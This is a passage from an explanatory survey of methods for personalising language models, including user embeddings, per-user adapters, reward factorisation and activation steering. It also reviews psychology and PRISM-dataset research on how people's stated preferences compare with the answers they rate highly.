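*e*ᵢ = *e*₀ + *o*ᵢ

where *e*₀ is a generic embedding shared by everybody and *o*ᵢ is that user's own offset. Tastes that most people share, such as a preference for accurate answers, can go into *e*₀, which leaves the offset to represent how the person differs from others.

In the cluster version, all users share a small set of embeddings *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, and each user has only a weight for each one:

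*e*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₖ*v*ₖ

Nadia might be represented by a mix of two embeddings, one that produces short answers, weighted 0.8, and one that produces friendly answers, weighted 0.2, although the learned clusters may not have such clear meanings.

Separate embeddings require far more numbers than clustered ones. With 1,500 users, ten tokens each and a width of 4,096, separate embeddings require 1,500 × 10 × 4,096 numbers, or about 61 million. With ten clusters, the shared embeddings require 10 × 10 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers and the users' weights another 15,000, or about 0.42 million in total. Both totals are small compared with a model's 8 billion parameters, but a million users would require about 41 billion numbers with separate embeddings and only about 10 million with clusters.

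Clusters also reduce how much the system has to learn about each person. PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants, or about five each. That is very little evidence for setting one person's 40,960 numbers, but it may be enough to set ten weights. However, the system loses any taste that no mixture of the clusters can produce. In the Reddit experiment, Li and colleagues' simulated workers had only two tastes, yet a version with two clusters served the minority much worse than one with five.

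### The P-DPO loss and new users

P-RLHF learns the embeddings and adjusts the language model at the same time, using a loss called P-DPO. It applies the DPO formula twice to each comparison, once with the user's identification number and once without it:

loss = −α log σ(*m*(*u*)) − (1 − α) log σ(*m*(0))

*m*(*u*) = β log[π(*a* | *x*, *t*, *u*) / π₀(*a* | *x*)] − β log[π(*b* | *x*, *t*, *u*) / π₀(*b* | *x*)]

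Here *t* is any text about the user and *u* is the user's number, which is 0 for an unknown user. The margin is *m*(*u*) when the model reads the user's own embedding and *m*(0) when it reads the generic one. The original model, π₀, receives no information about the user. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

Suppose Nadia chooses the shorter recipe but most other users prefer longer ones. With her own embedding, the margin might be 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55 as before. With the generic embedding, it might be −0.1, because other people's ratings have pushed that embedding towards long answers, and the loss is then 0.74. The total is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.74, about 0.65. Training can reduce the first term by changing Nadia's offset, which affects nobody else. In the second term, her choice is only one of many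 that shape the generic embedding, so that embedding ends up close to what pooled training would produce.

The second term is meant to help the model with new users. When Li and colleagues left it out by setting α to 1, the model did slightly better for the workers it had trained on, but its accuracy for other workers fluctuated widely during training.

A user who joins after training is given the generic embedding, so they get roughly the pooled model. Their ratings have no effect until the developer trains an embedding for them. Until then, the only personal information the model has is their request and any description they supply.

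For the three workers in the Reddit experiment who always chose the shorter summary, the personalised model learned to write nothing. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and under their rule it is, because an empty summary is always the shorter one. But the model can learn from such choices only that it should write less, not where to stop, unless the person sometimes rejects an answer that goes too far. A user can set that limit immediately with a written request for three sentences.

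### One adapter for each user

P-RLHF gives every user the same language model with a different opening to the prompt. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead gave each user some weights of their own. Their method, OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"), uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

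The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model's weights are arranged in tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If the first has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and the second has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the rank is 8. The two thin matrices contain 65,536 numbers in total at rank 8, and 524,288 at rank 64. The added weights are called an adapter. A program can attach a user's adapter to the model when that user logs in and remove it afterwards.

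OPPU has two stages. Tan, Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned a shared model on other users' data so that it could do the task. They then froze this model and trained a separate adapter on each person's history. Separate adapters give people some control over their data, because a user could in principle keep their own adapter and run the model privately. The adapter can also be combined with retrieved passages or a written profile, and the combination generally worked better than either part alone.

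This history consists of things the person wrote or decided, such as tweets, paper titles, film tags and product ratings, rather than comparative feedback. Training on it makes the model more likely to reproduce those things. An adapter trained on Nadia's messages would learn to write like Nadia, which would help with drafting her emails but wouldn't show how she likes a chatbot to answer her. A developer could train an adapter with the DPO loss instead, but would then need many comparisons from each person.

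OPPU needs a lot of data from each user. Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested it on the 100 people with the longest histories for each task. Depending on the task, these histories averaged between 56 items (film tags) and 960 items (product ratings). Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Fints* that new users often have fewer than ten past interactions. They add that an adapter stays out of date until the next round of training, and that training on new habits can overwrite what the adapter learned about old ones.

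Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, made the personal part much smaller. They designed their method for predicting how people will answer survey questions, where each person may have given only 20 to 40 answers. They first train one ordinary adapter on everybody's answers. A standard mathematical technique, singular value decomposition, then separates this adapter into a set of input patterns, a set of output patterns, and a strength for each link between them:

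shared adapter = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* hold the input patterns, the columns of *U* hold the output patterns, and Σ holds the strengths. Li, Jin and colleagues keep *U* and *V* the same for everybody and give user *u* only a small correction *C*ᵤ to the strengths:

personal adapter = *U* (Σ + *C*ᵤ) *V*ᵀ

At rank 64, the correction has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for an OPPU adapter of the same rank. Splitting the correction into two thinner matrices reduces the count to 2,048. An optional term of 8,192 numbers captures habits that the shared patterns cannot express. Training one person's correction takes a minute or two on a single high-end graphics processor.

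Like P-RLHF's clusters, Aplaud learns from many users' data how people can differ, then uses the individual's data only to place that person among the possibilities. This makes a small amount of personal data more useful, but it works best for people whose differences already appear in the training data.

### A weighted sum of shared rewards

The most economical use of this idea is to personalise the reward and leave the language model alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user *i*'s reward for answer *y* to request *x* as a weighted sum:

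*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = λᵢ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + λᵢ₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(*x*, *y*)

Each φ is a base reward, which scores some quality of the answer and is the same for everybody. Each λ is a weight specific to the user. Suppose the only base rewards are for formality and length, and Nadia's weights are 0.2 and −1. A recipe that scores 0 for formality and 2 for length has a reward of −2 for her. A second recipe that scores 1 for formality and 0.5 for length has a reward of −0.3. The difference is 1.7, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 85 per cent chance that she picks the second recipe.

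Shenfeld and colleagues learn the base rewards from users' choices instead of specifying them in advance. They arrange these choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that together reproduce most of the table, and these serve as a starting point for fitting the base rewards and the weights together. Without this starting point, the results varied much more between training runs. In one of their tests, using more than about six base rewards had little benefit.

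This step needs many people to judge the same pairs of answers, and most public datasets don't have such overlapping judgements. PRISM's participants each held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add choices made by simulated users. They acknowledge this limitation and call for a large dataset in which people's judgements overlap.

For a new user, the system already has the base rewards and needs to learn only about six weights. It shows the person two answers, records the choice and updates the weights. It then selects the pair for which it is least certain what the person will choose, given their earlier choices. If Nadia has already picked the shorter answer four times, another test of length would reveal little, so the system might ask her about formality. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way were as informative as more than 40 between random pairs. Shenfeld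 and colleagues put the total at 10 to 20 choices, and a trial with 28 volunteers used 15 from each.

One way to apply these weights is to generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest personal reward. Another is to let the reward influence the choice of words as the model writes. Both methods leave the language model's own weights unchanged but require extra computation for every answer.

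The few personal weights are also easier to interpret than an adapter. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each base reward and asked it for a label. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to qualities the researchers had built into their simulated users. A product could show people such labels next to their weights, although each label is another model's guess at what a score measures.

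The method assumes that a person's weights are the same for every request. If Nadia likes short recipes but long explanations of a medical test, a single weight for length cannot represent both preferences. One of the base rewards would have to score length differently for the two subjects, and it would learn this only if enough other users had the same preferences.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses mathematically when such a system can succeed. The users in the training data must differ enough that their weights together cover every quality that could change which answer is best for somebody. If none of them cares about humour, for example, the system cannot learn from their choices how to serve a later user who does. Kang measures failure by regret, the total reward that users miss by not getting their best answer. When the condition holds, regret stays below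 a fixed limit however long the system runs; otherwise it keeps growing for any learning method in the broad class that Kang considers. The proofs assume that each user has a single best answer, better than the alternatives by a clear margin. Kang also notes that the experimental evidence is mixed, with some studies finding that models without personalisation do just as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe two related methods. Variational Preference Learning trains a network to produce a user's embedding directly from a few of their choices, so a new user needs no separate fitting. PAL represents each user as a point in an abstract space and scores an answer by how close it is to that point.

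### Producing an adapter from a profile

OPPU needs a separate training run for every user. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, replaced those runs with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Their system, Profile-to-PEFT, first builds a text profile of the user. The language model summarises the user's history, and a retrieval system adds a few past items related to the current request. An embedding model converts this profile into a list of numbers. For each place in the language model that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork combines the list with a code for that place and outputs the adapter's weights.

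To train the hypernetwork, Tan, Zhang and colleagues gave it profiles based on the earlier part of many people's histories. They attached the adapters it produced to a fixed language model and adjusted the hypernetwork until the model could reproduce what those people did next. Adding users of different kinds steadily improved the results, but adding more users of the same kinds barely helped.

After this training, the system produces an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for OPPU. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so the system takes less total time than OPPU only after roughly 1,450 users.

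In this system, all the adapter's information about the user comes from a text profile. The summary contributes most to performance, since a version that used only the summary did almost as well as the full system, while one that used only retrieved items did much worse. Like summaries in prompts, the profile can leave out something important, but a user could also correct it and have a new adapter in under a second. The adapter saves the computation needed to read a long history with every request. Like OPPU, the system learns from what people wrote or decided rather than from their choices between answers.

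### Steering from a user's corrections

People often respond to an answer by asking for a change, such as "make it shorter" or "don't use a table". *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such corrections to personalise a model without any training. The paper points out that the way people write is a poor guide to what they want to read, since someone who asks a terse question doesn't necessarily want a terse answer. A correction is better evidence because it shows how the person wanted a particular answer to change.

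As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. UPSHIFT records these at one layer for the first answer in a conversation and for a later answer, written after the user's corrections. The best-performing version uses the last answer in the conversation as the later one and averages the activations over each whole answer. UPSHIFT subtracts the first answer's average from the later answer's, then averages the differences over all of the user's conversations to get a single list, the steering vector. When the user asks something new, the system adds a small multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model writes.

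The averaging is meant to separate lasting tastes from passing ones. If activations consisted of just two numbers, the first related to length and the second to subject, the differences in three conversations might be (−2, +1), (−2, −1.5) and (−2, +0.5). Their average is (−2, 0), which keeps the repeated request for brevity while the changes of subject cancel out. If the user wanted shorter answers in some conversations and longer ones in others, the first number would cancel out too.

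Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each with 60 conversations of four rounds. Another language model played the user and judged answers on new topics. With the best settings, steering raised the smaller of two models by 241 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. In a check on five of the users, replacing a user's own vector with someone else's lowered the score by 32 to 72 points. The two results come from different comparisons, but they suggest that much of the gain came from corrections most of these simulated users shared, which pooled training could also supply.

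Steering can also help a model apply a user's preferences. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects a preference from earlier in the conversation, steering raised the same model's score on written answers from 68.8 to 76.4 per cent.

Users still have to put their preferences into words when they correct an answer, but this is easier than writing a description. They only have to say what is wrong with the answer on the screen, without predicting or generalising. This would help someone who notices a preference only when an answer goes against it. It would be less help to the person in Sharma and colleagues' interviews who could see that a chart was wrong but couldn't explain how to fix it.

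A single vector also cannot easily represent a preference that depends on the task, such as brevity for recipes and detail for medical questions. Du and colleagues' Fints instead keeps a separate vector for each item in the user's history. It makes each vector by comparing the model's activations on relevant material from that user with its activations on random material from other people. For a new request, it combines the vectors from the most similar past items. Both methods need the model's activations, which closed commercial models don't provide. An UPSHIFT vector also belongs to one version of one model, so the developer may have to recalculate it after an update.

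### Comparing the methods

The table gives storage for a model with a width of 4,096 and adapters of rank 64. "Per matrix" means for each weight matrix the adapter changes, and a model can have many of these matrices.

| Method | Data from each user | Storage per user | What a new user gets | Can the user read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, individual | Comparisons, with an optional description | 40,960 numbers | The generic embedding and any description | Only the description |
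| P-RLHF, ten clusters | Comparisons, with an optional description | 10 weights | The generic embedding and any description | Only the description |
| OPPU | A history of the user's own writing or decisions, averaging 56 to 960 items in tests | 524,288 numbers per matrix | The shared model, until the developer trains an adapter | No |
| Aplaud | About 20 to 40 survey answers | 2,048 to 4,096 numbers per matrix, plus 8,192 with the extra term | The shared adapter, then a personal one after a minute or two of training | No |
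| Reward factorisation | 10 to 20 choices between selected pairs | About 6 weights | Personal weights as soon as they have made those choices | Partly, through labels that a model writes |
| Profile-to-PEFT | A profile, or a history for a model to summarise | The profile, and an adapter that the system can produce again when needed | A personal adapter in about half a second | The profile, but not the adapter |
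| UPSHIFT | Conversations containing corrections, 60 per user in the test | 4,096 numbers | The ordinary model, until they have made some corrections | No |

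## What psychology and market research found about self-reported preferences

Psychologists and market researchers were comparing people's choices with their descriptions of what they want decades before chatbots were personalised. Their results give only mixed support to the argument for training on feedback, which is that people reveal more by choosing between answers than by describing what they want. The reliability of a description depends largely on what people have to report. A person may know that they like one recipe better than another without knowing which features made the difference, and writing a user description requires naming those features.

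### Explaining a preference

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

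Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. A stocking's knit is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. They acknowledge that the shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than their subjects'.

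The same paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which people accurately reported what had influenced one of their judgements but not others. Women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Readers judged her and then said how each detail had influenced them. For judgements of her intelligence, the reported influence correlated with the actual influence at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility.

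Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect them. For intelligence, their guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Readers could therefore have been right because everybody knows that good grades suggest intelligence. This is a problem for user descriptions because a statement that any stranger could have guessed gives a model no information about the individual.

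The correlations compare group averages for only five details, so they are imprecise and don't show what any one reader knew about herself. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot observe. A reanalysis of the job-application data found evidence that readers had some access to those processes.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, but doubt people's accounts of what causes them. Nadia is the authority on "I liked that recipe" because it reports an evaluation, but "I like short recipes" identifies length as the cause of many evaluations, and she could be wrong about that.

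### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stocking experiment couldn't show which shoppers had given a false reason, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that could identify individuals who gave false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

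Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time. Including swaps they mentioned only in a later interview, the total was at most 26 per cent. People explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so at least some people still remembered their real reasons.

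The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people tasted jams or smelled teas, picked one, and then unknowingly sampled the other while explaining their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

These experiments cast doubt on people's explanations of their choices, but they also raise a problem for relying on the choices themselves. If people will accept a jam they have just rejected, some of their choices may rest on very slight preferences, and a model trained on those choices would learn little from them.

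### Giving reasons can change the preference

Asking people for reasons can also change what they choose. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students evaluate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both exercises made students' choices agree less with expert opinion, and evaluating every attribute also made students distinguish less sharply between the courses.

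A student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, measured people's own satisfaction instead. They asked 43 female students to rate five posters and take one home. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including two photographs of cats. Before rating the posters, 22 students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other 21 answered questions about their studies and career plans.

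Ninety-five per cent of the students who gave no reasons took a poster of a painting, compared with 64 per cent of those who gave reasons. On the day, the two groups rated the posters they took equally highly. When an experimenter telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others were, by about half a standard deviation.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be what they were responding to. People then adopt the opinion those reasons imply, and later drift back to their original taste. If the same thing happens when somebody writes a user description, the text will stay in the prompt after the opinion behind it has faded.

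A poster study with 43 students is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Analysing reasons also seems to affect knowledgeable people less. In an earlier experiment, it changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The students also had to justify their likes and dislikes, whereas a chatbot user can write "keep it short" without explaining why.

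### Preferences that depend on the question

So far, the choice has served as the standard against which to judge the explanation. But different ways of asking can produce different preferences even when nobody has to explain anything, as Slovic shows in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one experiment, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose |
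|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a riskier one, each worth 9 chips on average. They chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent asked more for the riskier one.

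A likely explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. Consistent with this, people in another experiment reversed their preferences 24 per cent of the time when the prizes were things like cinema passes, compared with 41 per cent when the prizes were money.

The gap can be much wider. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

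Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, particularly when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. Observing their choices is then another way to elicit a preference, and isn't necessarily more accurate than asking them. If a user asks for short answers but rates long ones higher, the user doesn't necessarily prefer long ones.

Constructed preferences can still become consistent. Economists eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and faced heavy penalties for inconsistency. Regular chatbot users get some of the same practice when they write an instruction, see how it changes the answers and revise it.

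### Stated weights and inferred weights

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to ask people how much each feature counts and compare their answers with their judgements. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, did this with two young stockbrokers. Each rated 128 invented companies, described by eleven factors such as dividend yield and the trend in earnings, on a nine-point scale from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it. Slovic varied the factors systematically so that he could calculate how far each one moved a broker's ratings. Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how important he felt they had been.

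The first broker's points were extremely close to the calculated weights, and the second broker's were less accurate. Their general self-descriptions were also right. The first considered himself a technical analyst, who relies on charts of price and trading volume, and he did give the chart factors more weight than his colleague did, who preferred company accounts. But the first broker had also said the 11 factors were the fewest he could comfortably work with, and only six had a significant effect of their own on his ratings.

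How well the brokers seemed to know their own weighting of the factors depended on how the weights were calculated. Suppose one factor moves a rating by 3 points and another by 1. Weights proportional to these effects are 75 and 25. A common alternative uses the squares of the effects, 9 and 1, which gives weights of 90 and 10. A broker who answered 75 and 25 would be exactly right by the first method and 15 points off by the second. Both of Slovic's brokers seemed to have poor insight when assessed by a measure based on squares.

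In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed research of this kind, mostly on stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. They concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and calculated weights. Although this conclusion supported their own argument, Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training, since clinicians and brokers learn explicit rules about what should count and could recite them without introspection. According to Chen, this research and later reviews show that self-insight is real but partial, and that its extent depends on how researchers measure it.

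For personalisation, an accurate answer needs to distinguish one person from another, but it can come from either introspection or a remembered rule. The two brokers' descriptions did distinguish them. The brokers had thought their approaches were similar, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

### Asking customers directly

Market researchers need such weights to predict which products people will buy, and they get them in two main ways. In a self-explicated survey, customers say how important each attribute is and how desirable each version of it would be. In conjoint analysis, customers rate or choose between whole products, and the researcher infers the weights from their answers, much as Slovic did with the brokers. Both methods usually treat a product's value as a weighted sum, as Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorisation does with the reward of an answer. Each attribute's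 weight is its importance, which is multiplied by a score for how desirable the product's version of that attribute is.

Suppose Nadia is choosing a recipe and gives speed a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. A quick but expensive recipe that scores 9 for speed and 4 for cost is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. A slow, cheap one that scores 3 and 9 is worth 4.8. In a self-explicated survey, she states the weights and scores herself. In conjoint analysis, she judges complete recipes, and researchers find the weights and scores that best reproduce her preferences.

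In a survey, people can say that everything is important, whereas conjoint analysis forces them to make trade-offs. But it takes far more work as the number of attributes grows. Eleven attributes with two versions each give 2,048 possible combinations. Slovic reduced these to 128 by assuming that complicated interactions between attributes were negligible, but one of his brokers still needed about 9 hours to rate them and the other about 10½.

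*Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement* (Srinivasan and Park, 1997) tested whether adding conjoint analysis to direct questions better predicted which jobs business students would choose. The combined method first asked each student which job attributes mattered most, then ran a conjoint analysis on those attributes and merged the two sets of results. The students' direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the combined method, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

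Job offers are well suited to direct questions because applicants already compare pay and location deliberately and have words for both. The result shows that asking people directly can match a more laborious method under good conditions, but it gives less reason to expect the same for the tone of a chatbot's answers.

Films are a closer comparison, because tastes in film are partly hard to describe. Sanner and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences*, collected people's opinions of particular films as well as written descriptions of their tastes. In a "near cold start", where a system knows very little about a user, language models that read only the written descriptions recommended films about as well as established methods that used opinions of individual films. The language models had little or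 no training for the task.

A few sentences can replace a handful of ratings. "I like slow science fiction" applies to hundreds of films, whereas a rating directly concerns only one. This advantage shrinks as ratings accumulate, and a specialised system such as TALLRec, given a long history of ratings, can do much better than one that reads text.

### Poor insight or poor measurement

Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will report an influence on their judgement accurately when they notice it, when it is a plausible reason for the judgement, and when there are few other plausible reasons. Clear rules and regular feedback also help. A vegetarian diet or a dislike of tables meets these conditions, but the order in which answers appear doesn't, because it seems too trivial to matter. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen, and of qualities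 they have few words for, such as tone of voice. Sharma and colleagues' interviewee who lacked "the right adjectives" had trouble with qualities of this second type.

Even a person with perfect insight can appear to have little. Measures of people's statements and choices both contain random error, which weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

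where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. If both reliabilities are 0.5, people whose statements match their tastes perfectly will show a correlation of only 0.5. Weights calculated from a few choices can easily be that unreliable.

Researchers may also measure something other than what the person meant. A user who asks for "informative" answers is describing an impression, which a researcher who counts words or numbers may miss. Chen lists this mismatch, and preferences that change with the request, as possible explanations other than poor self-insight. Chen also found that people's stated priorities for AI answers matched their ratings better when each quality was defined by other users' impressions rather than by features of the text.

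When people's choices don't match their stated preferences, the remedy depends on the cause. If people lack insight into their preferences, rewording the question won't help much, and a system should learn from their choices. If the choices are too noisy, the system needs more of them, or it can ask people what they prefer. Researchers can begin to distinguish these cases by asking people the same question twice and showing them the same pair of options twice. If someone picks a different option the second time, that choice is unreliable, regardless of what they said about their tastes.

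## What people say they want from AI compared with the responses they rate highly

Researchers can only compare what people say they want with what they rate highly if the same people provide both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains stated preferences and ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

### How PRISM recorded statements and ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023 and surveyed them. Participants rated statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on sliders from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". They also wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave, and a few about their own values.

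The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation. At the end, the participant rated the winning answer on the qualities in the survey, marked how much each had mattered in choosing it, and commented on the conversation in their own words.

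PRISM contains people's ratings, their general priorities, their reasons for particular choices and their free-form comments. Kirk and colleagues found that the priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons, and suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might explain this. They had told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings.

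### What the ratings rewarded

Even so, people rated longer answers more highly. In October 2026, Chen, with Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, analysed 29,347 answers to opening messages, rated by 1,396 of the participants. They compared each answer only with others to the same message, and adjusted for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature they measured.

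Ratings were 3.69 points higher for each standard deviation of similarity to the user's message, and 1.93 points higher for each standard deviation of lists and headings. They were 2.14 points lower for refusals and phrases such as "as an AI". Warnings and other cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points). The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusals, yet the features it left out accounted for slightly more of the variation in ratings than seven measures designed to match its questions. Part of the gap between statements and ratings is therefore due to the survey, which had no slider for people who wanted longer answers.

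These are associations, and longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more useful material. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so the result shows that people preferred a full paragraph to a thin one, but it doesn't show that they want essays. The preference seems to have lasted. When 530 of the participants returned in 2025 for the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that every additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57.

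### Broad priorities and perceived qualities

Most people say that nearly every quality is important. In PRISM, the average importance rating was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factual answers. Such ratings barely distinguish one person from another, so Chen converted them into relative priorities, meaning how far a person's rating of each quality was above or below their average rating. Thirty-three people had given all seven qualities the same score and so had no relative priorities.

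The next step was to test whether people who put a quality first also reward it more. Suppose a person's weight on a quality is the number of points by which their rating rises when an answer has one standard deviation more of it. Chen estimated

weight = β + γ × *S*

where β is the average person's weight and *S* is the priority this person gives to the quality. If γ (gamma) is zero, the stated priority is no help in predicting what the person rewards.

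The result depends on how each quality is measured. Chen first had a program count features of the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The average γ across the seven qualities was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so it was not clearly different from zero.

The second measure was other people's opinion of the model that wrote the answer. Chen averaged half of the participants' opinions of each model's factuality, safety and so on, and tested the other half's ratings against those averages. The average γ was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. When Chen estimated both kinds of γ together, as shown in the table, the averages fell to 0.00 for the first measure and 0.85 for the second.

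| Quality | Average importance | What the program measured | γ for the text measure | γ for others' opinion of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the person's description of their values | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Creative | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Warnings and cautious phrases | 0.32 | 0.88 |
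| Well written | 86.8 | Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Factual | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.71 |
| Helpful | 89.6 | Similarity to the user's message | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Each γ in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the differences between rows are less reliable than the difference between the two columns.

So if Nadia puts safety first, she probably won't give higher ratings to answers full of warnings, but she will tend to prefer models that other people consider safe. The text measures failed largely because they didn't capture what readers noticed. Cautious phrases were unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was, although people did think longer answers were more factual.

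The priorities carried some specific information beyond the models' general quality. Opinions of the 21 models were very similar across the seven qualities, with an average correlation of 0.92, which could mean that some models are better at everything. But when Chen paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, the average γ fell to −0.06, and with the models' general quality removed, γ was still 0.29. The comparison still favours the second measure in one respect, because averaging many people's opinions removes noise that remains in a count of phrases in a single answer.

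The effect is also small, at 0.93 points, or a sixth of the average effect of length. If a user description includes a wish for "factual" answers, the model still has to work out what makes an answer seem factual to that person, and adding more numbers may not make it seem so.

### Requests about particular answers

People did bring up length when they could write freely. Chen used a set of rules to find requests in the comments participants wrote after each conversation. Seven per cent of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones.

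Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen used only comments from earlier conversations to predict later ratings. By the main estimate, somebody who asked for shorter answers every time would give length 6.16 points less weight than somebody who never did, which would roughly cancel the average preference for longer answers. Hardly anyone asked nearly that often, so this figure extrapolates well beyond most of the data. The seven relative priorities, by contrast, gave no detectable information about the weight on length.

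The rules for flagging requests were crude. When a human coder checked a sample, about three-quarters of the flagged requests were genuine, but the rules had missed roughly four in five of the requests the coder found. Requests also had no detectable link with the weight given to length in the conversations they referred to, which is odd if both reflect the same taste. This may be because a single conversation, with at most four opening answers, provides too little data to measure that weight.

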